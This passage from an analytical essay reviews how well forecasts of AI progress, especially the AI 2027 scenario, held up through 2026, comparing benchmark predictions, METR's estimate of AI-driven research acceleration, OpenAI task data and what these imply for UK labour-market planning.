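A score of 65% means that progress was slower than forecast, but many other forecasters underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

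The result of checking a forecast depends on the measure. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents overestimated the end-of-year SWE-bench score, predicting 88% when the actual score was 81%, but predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' combined revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* adds that people may expect transformative AI later because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it, not because they expect lower scores. For them, benchmark scores that matched the forecasts would be weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

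### The newer gradings

In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of progress from 65% to a range of 70–90%, with a working figure of about 75% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Some of the increase may not reflect faster progress, because the project had also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and started estimating uplift separately for public and internal models.

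The update was more critical of the story's politics. The section on early 2026, which predicted the automation of coding, had held up well. But China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort, which the story predicted it would do in mid-2026, and the leading US companies were less secure than predicted. The largest numerical error was in the public's interest in AI, which did not increase in the chosen survey. The story would therefore have helped a planner more with anticipating better coding tools than with international policy.

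A very different comparison came in November. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the story. Under the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4%.

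The summer score mostly described how far AI had come, while the November comparison described how much AI was now speeding up further progress. AI can be behind a story's schedule on the first measure and ahead of it on the second. If the acceleration is real and lasts, the earlier method, which stretched all the dates by a constant factor, will give dates that are too late.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the acceleration is real. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report, saying it could help competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the estimate unsurprising but notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate had not changed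 apart from one jump. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. At the low end of METR's range, the five-month lead would probably disappear.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on work inside OpenAI to reach the opposite conclusion. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* implies. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which studied a different company and measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. AI could be improving rapidly on such tests while struggling with messier work. The messier work probably matters more for *AI 2027*'s timeline, since AI would have to do it to take over research completely.

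Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to become able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will become able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he argues that a plan is inadequate if it assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, and equally inadequate if it fails when they do come later.

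The UK government's scenarios meet only half of that standard, because AI reaches a similar level in Take-Off no earlier than 2029. The labour ministry might therefore add stagnation at one end of its table and a Take-Off that begins in 2027 at the other. In the 2027 scenario, even the flexible programme could fail, because the jobs might disappear before the colleges had added any places.
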